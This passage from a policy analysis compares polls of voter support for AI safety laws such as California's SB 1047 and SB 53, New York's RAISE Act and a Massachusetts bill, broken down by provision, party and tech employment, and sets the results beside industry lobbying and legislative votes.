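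MassINC then asked about nine separate duties, in rotating order. The totals below come from MassINC Polling Group's one-page summary, *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026). The last two columns compare each duty with SB 53 and with the RAISE Act as agreed in December 2025.

| Duty on big AI companies | Strongly support | All support | Oppose | In SB 53? | In the RAISE Act? |
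|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give notice within 24 hours of an urgent problem that could soon kill or seriously injure people | 79% | 90% | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| "Protect AI company employees who report serious AI safety problems from retaliation" | 74% | 88% | 6% | Only staff who handle incident risk | No |
| "Update their safety plan at least once a year" | 68% | 87% | 6% | Yearly review, with updates as needed | Same as SB 53 |
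| "Tell the Massachusetts Attorney General about serious AI safety problems within 15 days" | 68% | 86% | 7% | Yes, but to the emergency services office | Stricter: 72 hours |
| "Publicly explain how they handle major risks" | 66% | 86% | 8% | Yes | Yes |
| "Publicly explain any major change they make to their safety plan" | 64% | 85% | 8% | Yes | Yes |
| "Check whether safety steps are working" | 70% | 85% | 7% | Yes, by the company's own methods | Same as SB 53 |
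| "Regularly check whether their AI systems could cause very serious harm" | 70% | 84% | 9% | Yes, by the company's own methods | Same as SB 53 |
| "Pay up to $1 million for each violation" | 56% | 77% | 11% | Yes | Yes, and $3 million for a repeat |

In several rows, respondents rated something broader than the laws contain. "Serious AI safety problems" would include many near misses that neither state makes companies report. The employee protection they rated covers anyone at an AI company, as did the whistleblower question in the Carnegie survey of Californians, where 79% were in favour.

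Support for the nine duties averages 85%, 10 points above support for the package, which contained much the same duties. SB 1047's main requirement also had more support on its own than the whole bill did.

Respondents didn't approve of everything. Only 50% supported a fund to help companies develop and use AI, and 31% opposed it.

### Party differences in Massachusetts

Strong support, averaged across the nine duties, was 75% among Democrats, 71% among independents and others, and 56% among Republicans, according to the pollster's slides, *How Massachusetts Sees AI* (Koczela, 2026). The 19-point gap between Democrats and Republicans has a margin of error of around 8 points, so it is very unlikely to be chance. Strong support also differed more by party than by any other grouping on the slide. The averages for groups by sex, age, race and income were all between 63% and 73%.

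The slide doesn't show how many Republicans supported the duties only somewhat, so the gap in total support could be much smaller. In the Carnegie survey, the gap on protecting whistleblowers was 15 points for strong support and 2 points for total support.

The Boston public broadcaster GBH misreported this result, giving 56% as the average support among all respondents. It also said that three-quarters of voters favoured rules that would create a commission on AI, though the question hadn't mentioned a commission.

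### The separate provisions of SB 1047

In July 2024, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked Californians about eight provisions of SB 1047, one at a time and without presenting arguments. The last column leaves out people who weren't sure.

| Provision of SB 1047 | Support | Oppose | Not sure | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measures against hazardous capabilities | 74% | 5% | 20% | 94% |
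| Emergency shutdown | 73% | 6% | 20% | 92% |
| Cybersecurity, testing, safety protocols and risk management | 73% | 9% | 18% | 89% |
| Liability for catastrophic harm | 70% | 9% | 20% | 89% |
| Tests for the capacity to cause catastrophic harm | 67% | 11% | 22% | 86% |
| Cloud providers track who builds AI models | 59% | 11% | 31% | 84% |
| Public computing platform | 54% | 11% | 35% | 83% |
| New state division to oversee compliance | 53% | 13% | 34% | 80% |

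AIPI's poll doesn't measure support for disclosure rules. AIPI asked about safety protocols only together with testing and cybersecurity, and didn't ask about publishing them.

Among people who took a side, 91% in Massachusetts wanted companies to explain publicly how they handle major risks, and 86% in California wanted tests. Support for fines in Massachusetts and liability in California was closer still, at 88% and 89%. Among all respondents, the gap between disclosure and testing was much wider, at 86% and 67%, because AIPI's respondents in California were far more likely to say that they weren't sure. That may be because they had fewer answers to choose from.

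Comparing answers from the same people avoids most of these problems. In Massachusetts, the two duties to check for danger got 84% and 85% support, and the two duties to explain things publicly got 86% and 85%. Strong support was slightly higher for the checks. Voters evidently didn't find testing more controversial than publication, at least when companies would do the testing themselves.

The new division, the only state body in the AIPI list, had the least support. Massachusetts voters were more comfortable with public enforcement when asked who should enforce the rules. Thirty-nine per cent chose a separate state agency or commission, 33% chose the Attorney General and 13% thought AI companies should mostly enforce their own rules.

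### The changes Anthropic wanted in 2024

AIPI's second poll on SB 1047, in early August 2024, offers some evidence of what voters would choose if they had to give something up, which ratings of separate provisions don't show. Anthropic had told California legislators that it would support SB 1047 if they weakened parts of it, and AIPI asked voters about the main changes.

Sixty-five per cent supported the bill as written and 25% opposed it, with support from 72% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans. The AI Policy Institute reported that voters preferred the stricter option on each change after hearing arguments on both sides:

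| Stricter option | Chose it | Weaker option | Chose it | What SB 53 did a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the bill as strict as it was | 55% | Make it less strict | 23% | Much less strict overall |
| Enforce safety standards before any harm | 69% | Hold companies liable only after catastrophic harm | 17% | Fines without harm, but only for breaking the company's own plan or the disclosure rules |
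| Protect whistleblowers broadly, contractors included | 69% | Protect only direct employees who report breaches of the safety plan | 17% | Narrow protection |
| Keep the new state division | 56% | Remove it | 16% | No new regulator |
| No redactions in published safety protocols | 51% | Allow redactions | 25% | Redactions allowed |

The last row is the only result from either year about the quality of disclosure. Half of these voters didn't want companies to black out parts of their published protocols. SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets and material that could endanger security. That exception is reasonable, but it makes plans harder for outsiders to check.

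AIPI paraphrases the poll questions in its release, so it is hard to judge how balanced the arguments were. The poll's weaker enforcement option was also weaker than the change Anthropic had requested. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, that change let the Attorney General sue when critical harm was imminent as well as after it had happened. Some of the 69% might have accepted that version.

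Many voters who would have preferred a stronger bill apparently backed a weaker one too. On 15 August 2024, a legislative committee amended SB 1047 to limit lawsuits before harm occurs and to remove the state division. Anthropic then moved to cautious support, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). A month later, a poll that AIPI wrote with Dean Ball described the amended bill and found 62% in favour and 25% against, almost the same as before the changes.

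### Standards, no regulation or a ban

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) tested broader alternatives in a national survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. AIPI calls the questions "forced choices" in its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), but respondents could answer "not sure", and 12% to 19% did so on the questions below. The full wording is in AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026).

| Stronger option | Weaker option | Chose stronger | Chose weaker | Not sure |
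|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation of AI systems | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation of AI systems | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Formal safety review before release | Light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 14% |
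| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |

Voters chose a ban over no regulation but standards over a ban, which suggests that many wanted an option between the extremes. In the four comparisons without a ban, 61% to 77% of Republicans and 67% to 82% of Democrats chose the stronger option.

AIPI didn't offer voters a transparency law, which would fall somewhere between "no regulation" and "mandatory standards". The nearest option was company-led standards, under which companies would write and follow their own safety standards and judge whether they were meeting them. SB 53 also lets companies write the standards, but it makes them publish them and lets the Attorney General fine them for violations. Voters who saw SB 53 as mostly company-led would probably want something stronger, going by the 62% to 24% result, but those who cared most about publication and fines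 might be satisfied with it.

Poll results can change a lot with the alternative offered. When AIPI asked whether to ban new data centres locally or allow them with no special rules for AI, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was to allow them with safety requirements, 38% did. Support for a transparency law could vary just as much depending on whether voters compared it with no law or with compulsory testing.

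Two other questions in the survey allow a fairer comparison, since AIPI gave arguments for and against both proposals. Seventy-one per cent supported a bill requiring safety tests before release, and 13% opposed it. A bill to protect AI whistleblowers, which is part of the transparency approach, had 69% support and 14% opposition. The difference in support was within the margin of error, even though respondents were told that opponents said the testing bill would slow innovation and give the government too much control.

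An earlier AI Policy Institute poll asked voters to choose among four approaches, from pausing AI to letting companies develop it freely. *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* reports that 80% chose mandatory standards with a government board that would certify safety before each release. That system is far stricter than SB 53 or SB 1047, so voters are at least open to strong rules when a question makes them sound orderly.

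### Approval isn't preference

People who support a disclosure law may want only disclosure, may also want testing and liability, or may see disclosure as better than nothing. All three groups would give the same answer to MassINC's question. In that poll, 86% supported public explanations and 84% supported regular checks for danger, so at least 70% (86 + 84 − 100) must have supported both, and at most 30% could have supported only one.

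The 67% of respondents who supported SB 1047's testing provision in July 2024 might still have supported a law without it. When AIPI asked those respondents how strict the bill was, most chose the middle answer, but more wanted a tougher bill (25%) than a milder one (14%).

When Massachusetts voters had to choose, 59% said the government should oversee companies whose models create serious risks, and 23% said companies should be responsible for safety without government interference. That 59% is well below the 75% who supported the package, as is usual when people have to choose between options. Disclosure laws and testing laws both count as government oversight, so this question doesn't measure which one voters prefer.

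No published poll seems to have asked voters to choose between a disclosure law and one with required testing or liability. Polls on broader choices suggest that a majority might choose the stronger law, particularly if the question mentioned catastrophic risks and left out the costs. The polls don't show that voters prefer disclosure rules or that they reject them as too weak.

### What the sponsors chose to ask

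Anthropic had a clear interest in the Massachusetts poll. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the company among SB 53's supporters, and the nine duties closely resemble that law. A company that already publishes safety plans loses little when a law makes its rivals do the same. Anthropic had also endorsed the safety rules in the Massachusetts bill, according to State House News Service's *Poll: Voters Want Guardrails on Large AI Companies* (2026). The House had dropped those rules, and MassINC released the poll results in the week of the Senate debate.

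The most obvious effect on the questionnaire is that MassINC didn't ask about outside audits, a ban on risky releases or lawsuits after a disaster. The Massachusetts Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights* says that its bill would set up a commission to consider, among other things, whether to require audits. The omissions may be innocent, since a pollster testing a bill would naturally ask about the duties already in it. Anthropic didn't oppose all stronger rules, either. *Anthropic's AI Policy Blueprint* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that the company had proposed mandatory testing two weeks before the interviews began.

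AIPI has the opposite incentive. It campaigns for strict rules, so it benefits from showing that voters want more than companies offer. Its weaker options tend to be unattractive, and the headline 78% came from a question where the alternative was no regulation. The report says AIPI paired each option "against its strongest objection", but that question didn't mention slower innovation or any other drawback of standards. When AIPI stated the objections to government testing of AI models, support was 59%. The report also claims that every oversight measure tested got more than 65% support among Republicans, although its own figures show 61% for government-led standards.

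Neither sponsor compared disclosure rules with stronger laws, perhaps unintentionally, though that comparison would have been the most informative about SB 53. Anthropic paid for ratings of disclosure rules alone, and AIPI compared stronger laws with alternatives that left out disclosure. By August, Massachusetts was debating a state process for evaluating the safety of AI models, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Split as Massachusetts Pushes Nation’s Toughest AI Safety Rules* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about it. The June poll had covered only checks that companies would run themselves.

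## Did the narrower design reduce opposition among Republicans and people who work in tech?

The polls don't show that the narrower design reduced opposition in either group. Republicans were much closer to Democrats in 2025 than in most of the 2024 polls, but the change is too small to measure between polls that asked similar questions. Most tech workers already supported SB 1047, and no 2025 poll seems to report their answers separately. Some AI companies softened their position, but they were reacting to the text of the bill, which few voters knew.

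### Republicans and Democrats

The table below compares the main results that pollsters published by party. "Independents" includes the voters Beacon calls unaffiliated.

| Poll | What respondents judged | Opposing arguments | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Party gap (points) | Margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder, May 2024 | Testing bill, unnamed | No | 82% | 73% | 73% | 9 | ±7 |
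| AIPI, July 2024 | SB 1047 | Yes | 71% | 51% | 44% | 27 | ±12 |
| AIPI, early August 2024 | SB 1047 | Unclear | 72% | 62% | 57% | 15 | ±11 |
| AIPI and Ball, September 2024 | SB 1047 | Yes | 68% | 58% | 53% | 15 | ±8 |
| Same poll, naming people on each side | Supporters' side of the debate | Yes | 50% | 45% | 47% | 3 | ±8 |
| Beacon, May 2025 | RAISE Act | Unclear | 87% | 71% | 82% | 5 | ±5 |
| Carnegie, summer 2025 | Whistleblower protection | No | 86% | – | 84% | 2 | ±7 |
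| MassINC, summer 2026 | Nine duties, strong support only | No | 75% | 71% | 56% | 19 | ±8 |

AIPI doesn't publish how many Democrats and Republicans it interviewed. Its July totals are consistent with a sample that was about 48% Democratic and 27% Republican, and the margins for the 2024 polls are calculated assuming that mix.

The gap fell from 27 points on SB 1047 in July 2024 to 5 points on the RAISE Act ten months later, which could be evidence that the transparency design won Republicans over. The 22-point drop has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it is unlikely to be chance.

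But AIPI's respondents had read the case against the bill, which seems to reduce support more among Republicans than among Democrats. AIPI's July crosstabs show this within a single sample. When AIPI asked about requiring safety measures, without any arguments, 83% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans were in favour. When it asked about the whole bill, with arguments from both sides, support was 12 points lower among Democrats and 22 points lower among Republicans. Among Democrats, opposition was 1% on the safety measures and 10% on the bill; among Republicans, it was 9% and 33%. The gap in support between the parties grew from 17 points to 27 among the same people, though some of this may reflect real doubts about the rest of the bill.

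Binder's poll is a better match for Beacon's because it used a similar description and included no opposing arguments. Its party gap was 9 points. The gap in Beacon's poll was 4 points smaller, but that difference is within its margin of error of about 9 points. David Binder Research also reported that support grew by a few points in each party after voters heard more about the bill, so the extra detail apparently didn't divide the parties.

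New York Republicans may differ from California Republicans, though. Both polls also apparently described a testing law, so even a real fall in the gap couldn't be attributed to the transparency design.

### What else divides the parties

Opposing arguments don't always widen the gap between Democrats and Republicans. When the September poll named people and groups on each side, the gap in support fell to 3 points. The supporters it named included Elon Musk and the critics included Nancy Pelosi, according to the AI Policy Institute, so both parties had reasons to hesitate. Compared with the poll's first question, support was 18 points lower among Democrats and only 6 points lower among Republicans.

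Mentioning Governor Newsom may have widened the partisan gap on SB 1047 in July. When the AI Policy Institute asked whether state legislators should vote for the bill, 56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans said yes. When it asked whether Newsom should sign the same bill, 66% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans said yes. The gap was 28 points instead of 17, almost entirely because more Democrats said yes.

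The content of the law also matters. The next table shows support for each provision of SB 1047 by party and by whether respondents worked in tech.

| Provision of SB 1047 | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap (points) | Works in tech | Doesn't work in tech | In SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New state division | 68% | 36% | 32 | 71% | 51% | No |
| Cloud providers track who builds models | 70% | 49% | 21 | 65% | 58% | No |
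| Public computing platform | 64% | 46% | 18 | 53% | 54% | Yes, if funded |
| Safety measures | 83% | 66% | 17 | 71% | 75% | Only what the company promises |
| Cybersecurity, testing, protocols | 83% | 66% | 17 | 77% | 73% | Only what the company promises |
| Liability for catastrophic harm | 80% | 63% | 17 | 73% | 70% | No |
| Tests for catastrophic capability | 75% | 59% | 16 | 60% | 68% | No |
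| Emergency shutdown | 79% | 70% | 9 | 70% | 74% | No |

The new state division split the parties far more than any other provision, even though the question included no arguments against it. The narrower design could therefore plausibly have reduced Republican opposition by leaving out a new regulator. But removing the liability and testing provisions, the changes that mattered most to companies, wouldn't have helped much, since the parties were no further apart on those than on safety protocols. The average gap between the parties was 19 points for the five provisions that SB 53 dropped and 17 points for the three it kept in some form.

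The division had also been removed from SB 1047 by the September poll, which still found a 15-point gap. But the poll question mentioned a new state board, so Republicans may have been reacting to that.

### Republicans and disclosure rules

The Massachusetts poll is the only one in the table that asked about duties like those in SB 53. Koczela reports a 19-point gap in strong support, which is weak evidence about opposition.

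The poll's totals limit how high Republican opposition could have been. On average, about 7.4% of voters opposed each of the nine duties. According to the MassINC Polling Group, 31% of the sample were Republicans or leaned Republican. Even if every opponent had been a Republican, opposition among Republicans would have averaged 24%. The real figure must be lower, because some Democrats and independents surely objected too.

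In AIPI's July 2024 poll, Republican opposition to the eight provisions of SB 1047 averaged 14%. The Massachusetts figure could be higher or lower than the one for SB 1047.

Republican voters may feel less strongly about AI rules of any kind. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in June and July that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans nationally thought there was too little regulation of AI. Similar shares, 8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans, thought there was too much. Republicans were more likely to think the current amount was about right, at 31% compared with 12% of Democrats.

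The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* makes a stronger claim. It reports that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict AI regulation, and that party made no significant difference after the researchers controlled for race, education, ideology and other traits. But party and ideology overlap so much that controlling for ideology hides most of the effect of party, because a party gap largely reflects conservatives being less keen on regulation.

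Neither survey asked about state laws, and hearing opposing arguments could change respondents' answers, as it did in July 2024. But few Republicans oppose AI rules when pollsters ask about them in general terms, so a narrower bill has little opposition to reduce.

### Unaffiliated voters in New York

In Shelter's figures for the RAISE Act, unaffiliated voters were the least supportive group. Their support was 11 points lower than Republicans', with a margin of error of around 10 points on the difference.

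Independents tend to be undecided rather than opposed. Asked whether Newsom should sign SB 1047, 40% of independents said yes, 13% wanted a veto and 47% weren't sure. Among Republicans, 38% said yes and 28% wanted a veto. If New York's unaffiliated voters were similar, many of those who didn't support the RAISE Act had no opinion on it, and a milder bill would not have won them over unless they heard about it.

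### Tech workers supported SB 1047

In July 2024, 64% of the tech workers in AIPI's sample supported SB 1047 and 17% opposed it, compared with 58% and 20% of everyone else, and 59% and 20% overall. The tech workers had read the opponents' arguments, so they had some idea of what their employers might fear.

AIPI doesn't report how many respondents work in tech, but the number can be estimated because each total is a weighted average of the results for people who work in tech and people who don't. Support for the new state division, for example, was 71% in tech, 51% outside it and 53% overall, which implies that tech workers were about a tenth of the sample. The results for all the questions, allowing for rounding, put the share between 8% and 14%, or roughly 80 to 140 people.

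With 110 tech workers, the margin of error on the 64% support would be about 9 points, but AIPI's uneven weighting probably raises it to about 15 points. The margin on the 17% opposition is probably about 12 points. The data therefore make it unlikely that most tech workers opposed the bill, but they don't show that tech workers were more supportive than other Californians.

AIPI's tech worker label covers both an engineer at OpenAI and an office IT technician. The people most affected by SB 1047 worked at a few companies, and a sample of this size might not include any of them.

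Twenty-three per cent of tech workers opposed compulsory tests for catastrophic capability, compared with 9% of everyone else, so a bill without required tests might suit them better. But tech workers were also 20 points more likely than everyone else to support the new state division, which SB 53 also dropped. Both differences are at or just beyond the margin of error, and with this many questions, at least one difference this large could easily arise by chance.

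Tech workers were also a little more likely than other Californians to think the bill was too aggressive (19% against 13%) or not aggressive enough (31% against 25%). Among those who wanted a change, more would have been disappointed by SB 53 than pleased by it.

AIPI's announcement of the poll, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, misreports tech workers' support. It gives 60% for liability and 70% for testing, while the crosstabs show 73% and 60%. Whoever wrote the release seems to have copied from the wrong questions, since 60% is the figure for testing and 70% is the figure for emergency shutdown. The same mistake would explain the release's wrong total for testing among all respondents.

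### No equivalent poll in 2025

No 2025 poll on AI rules in either state seems to have published results for tech workers, so the 64% can't be compared with a 2025 figure. Shelter's article doesn't break down support by occupation.

*California AI Compass* comes closest to polling people who work in tech, since the researchers interviewed extra "tech-savvy adults", but that group could include a student who uses chatbots every day and leave out a warehouse manager at a tech company. The Market Optimists, one of the groups most likely to work in tech, still preferred strong laws to trusting companies, though by the narrowest margin of any group.

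Carnegie's survey breaks down results by region rather than occupation. Bay Area respondents were about as likely as those in other regions to put safety ahead of innovation, but this is weak evidence about tech workers because most people in the Bay Area don't work in tech.

Annenberg's national figures for 2026 include heavy AI users, another imperfect stand-in for people who work in tech. Among heavy users, 63% thought there was too little regulation, compared with 71% of people who didn't use AI at all. But heavy users were also less likely to think there was too much (6% against 13%).

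### Which companies and trade groups moved

Organisations did respond to the narrower design. Anthropic had cautiously supported SB 1047 after its amendments and was the first major AI developer to endorse SB 53, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Meta called the law "a positive step". KQED presents this as other developers backing Wiener's effort "this time around", but Meta's statement refers to a law rather than a bill, so Meta may have given up little by making it.

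OpenAI was less enthusiastic. In August 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* read this as a request for a way around the state's requirements.

The trade groups changed their arguments more than their position. In 2024, opponents including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the trade group Chamber of Progress warned that liability would stifle small developers. In 2025, the industry complained about needless paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. Transformer reported that lobbyists made these complaints mostly in Wiener's office instead of in op-eds.

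The California Chamber of Commerce, which had led the coalition against SB 1047, at first opposed SB 53 slightly less firmly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis, listed the Chamber and a group of tech trade associations as opposed unless the bill changed. The committee proposed adding yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators later removed them. By September, the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) still listed the Chamber among eight registered opponents, none of them AI developers. The others included TechNet, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Business Software Alliance.

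Chamber of Progress objected to SB 53 on four grounds:

- The definition of catastrophic risk was too vague and covered hypothetical dangers.
- A threshold of $100 million in computing costs would catch the wrong companies.
- Detailed safety protocols would burden startups.
- Published reports could expose business secrets or show attackers where a model was weak.

The thresholds in the final text are based on computing operations and company revenue instead of computing costs, so the complaint about them no longer applied. The burden on startups would be small, since developers with revenue of $500 million or less don't have to publish a safety protocol. The worry about secrets is more reasonable, although the law allows redactions.

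Chamber of Progress, the Business Software Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the RAISE Act too. They joined NetChoice, TechFreedom and others in signing a letter to New York's legislative leaders, which the R Street Institute published as *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. The signatories objected to yearly independent audits, fines tied to spending on computing, and liability for other people's misuse of a model.

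The letter was about an early draft. By the time legislators passed the bill in June, they had removed the audits and set fixed maximum fines, which answered part of the case against it. But the signatories also argued that regulation was premature and that New York shouldn't act as a national regulator. A narrower state law doesn't answer those objections, which may be why groups that oppose state AI laws on principle changed their positions less than companies worried about particular duties.

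### How legislators voted

SB 53 had only Democratic sponsors, but Republicans supported an early version that covered only whistleblowers and public computing. The California Senate passed that version by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May 2025, and the Senate Rules Committee lists all ten Republicans among the senators in favour.

The final version had more opponents. According to LegiScan, it passed the Assembly by 59 to 7 on 12 September, with 14 members not voting, and the Senate by 29 to 8 the next day, with 3 not voting. These totals aren't broken down by party, but they mean that at most seven of the 20 Republicans in the Assembly and eight of the 10 in the Senate voted no. Some of the Assembly members who didn't vote may also have opposed the bill, since California legislators often withhold a vote instead of voting no.

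Most of the no votes probably came from Republicans. If so, Republican senators turned against the bill after it gained its transparency requirements. That doesn't show they would have been equally opposed to SB 1047, which required much more of companies.

Legislators' votes are also a poor guide to what their voters think. In Carnegie's survey, more Republicans opposed the public computing cluster than supported it, yet every Republican senator had voted for a bill that would create a consortium to plan one.

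### Quieter lobbying and voters' opinions

The companies' softer tone in 2025 isn't evidence that voters had become less opposed. The campaign against SB 1047 was loud, but majorities supported the bill in every published Californian poll except the Chamber of Commerce's. If lobbying reflected public opinion, support should have been much weaker, especially among tech workers.

Companies also had reasons to soften their opposition that didn't apply to voters. Transformer noted that most large developers already published safety policies and descriptions of their models, though inconsistently, so SB 53 would mostly make them do it reliably. Legislators had also just removed the audit requirement and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Voters had no compliance costs, and few would have heard about either amendment.

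Dean Ball, the critic who had helped write AIPI's September poll, told Transformer he doubted that required disclosures about biological risks would make the average American trust AI companies more, though he still thought the bill might be worthwhile. This is only his opinion, but it fits the Californian surveys in which people worried more about privacy and fraud than about weapons.

Lobbying may not have softened much, either. In the weeks before the final vote, Meta launched a political fund in California, and Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman backed another, called Leading the Future. Transformer described both as efforts to discourage AI regulation.

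The narrower design may still have kept some Republicans from turning against SB 53 by giving companies less reason to campaign against it, even if those voters never learned what was in the bill. Republican support for SB 1047 was much lower when people had just read the arguments against it, and fewer of those arguments appeared in public in 2025. No published poll measured this effect.
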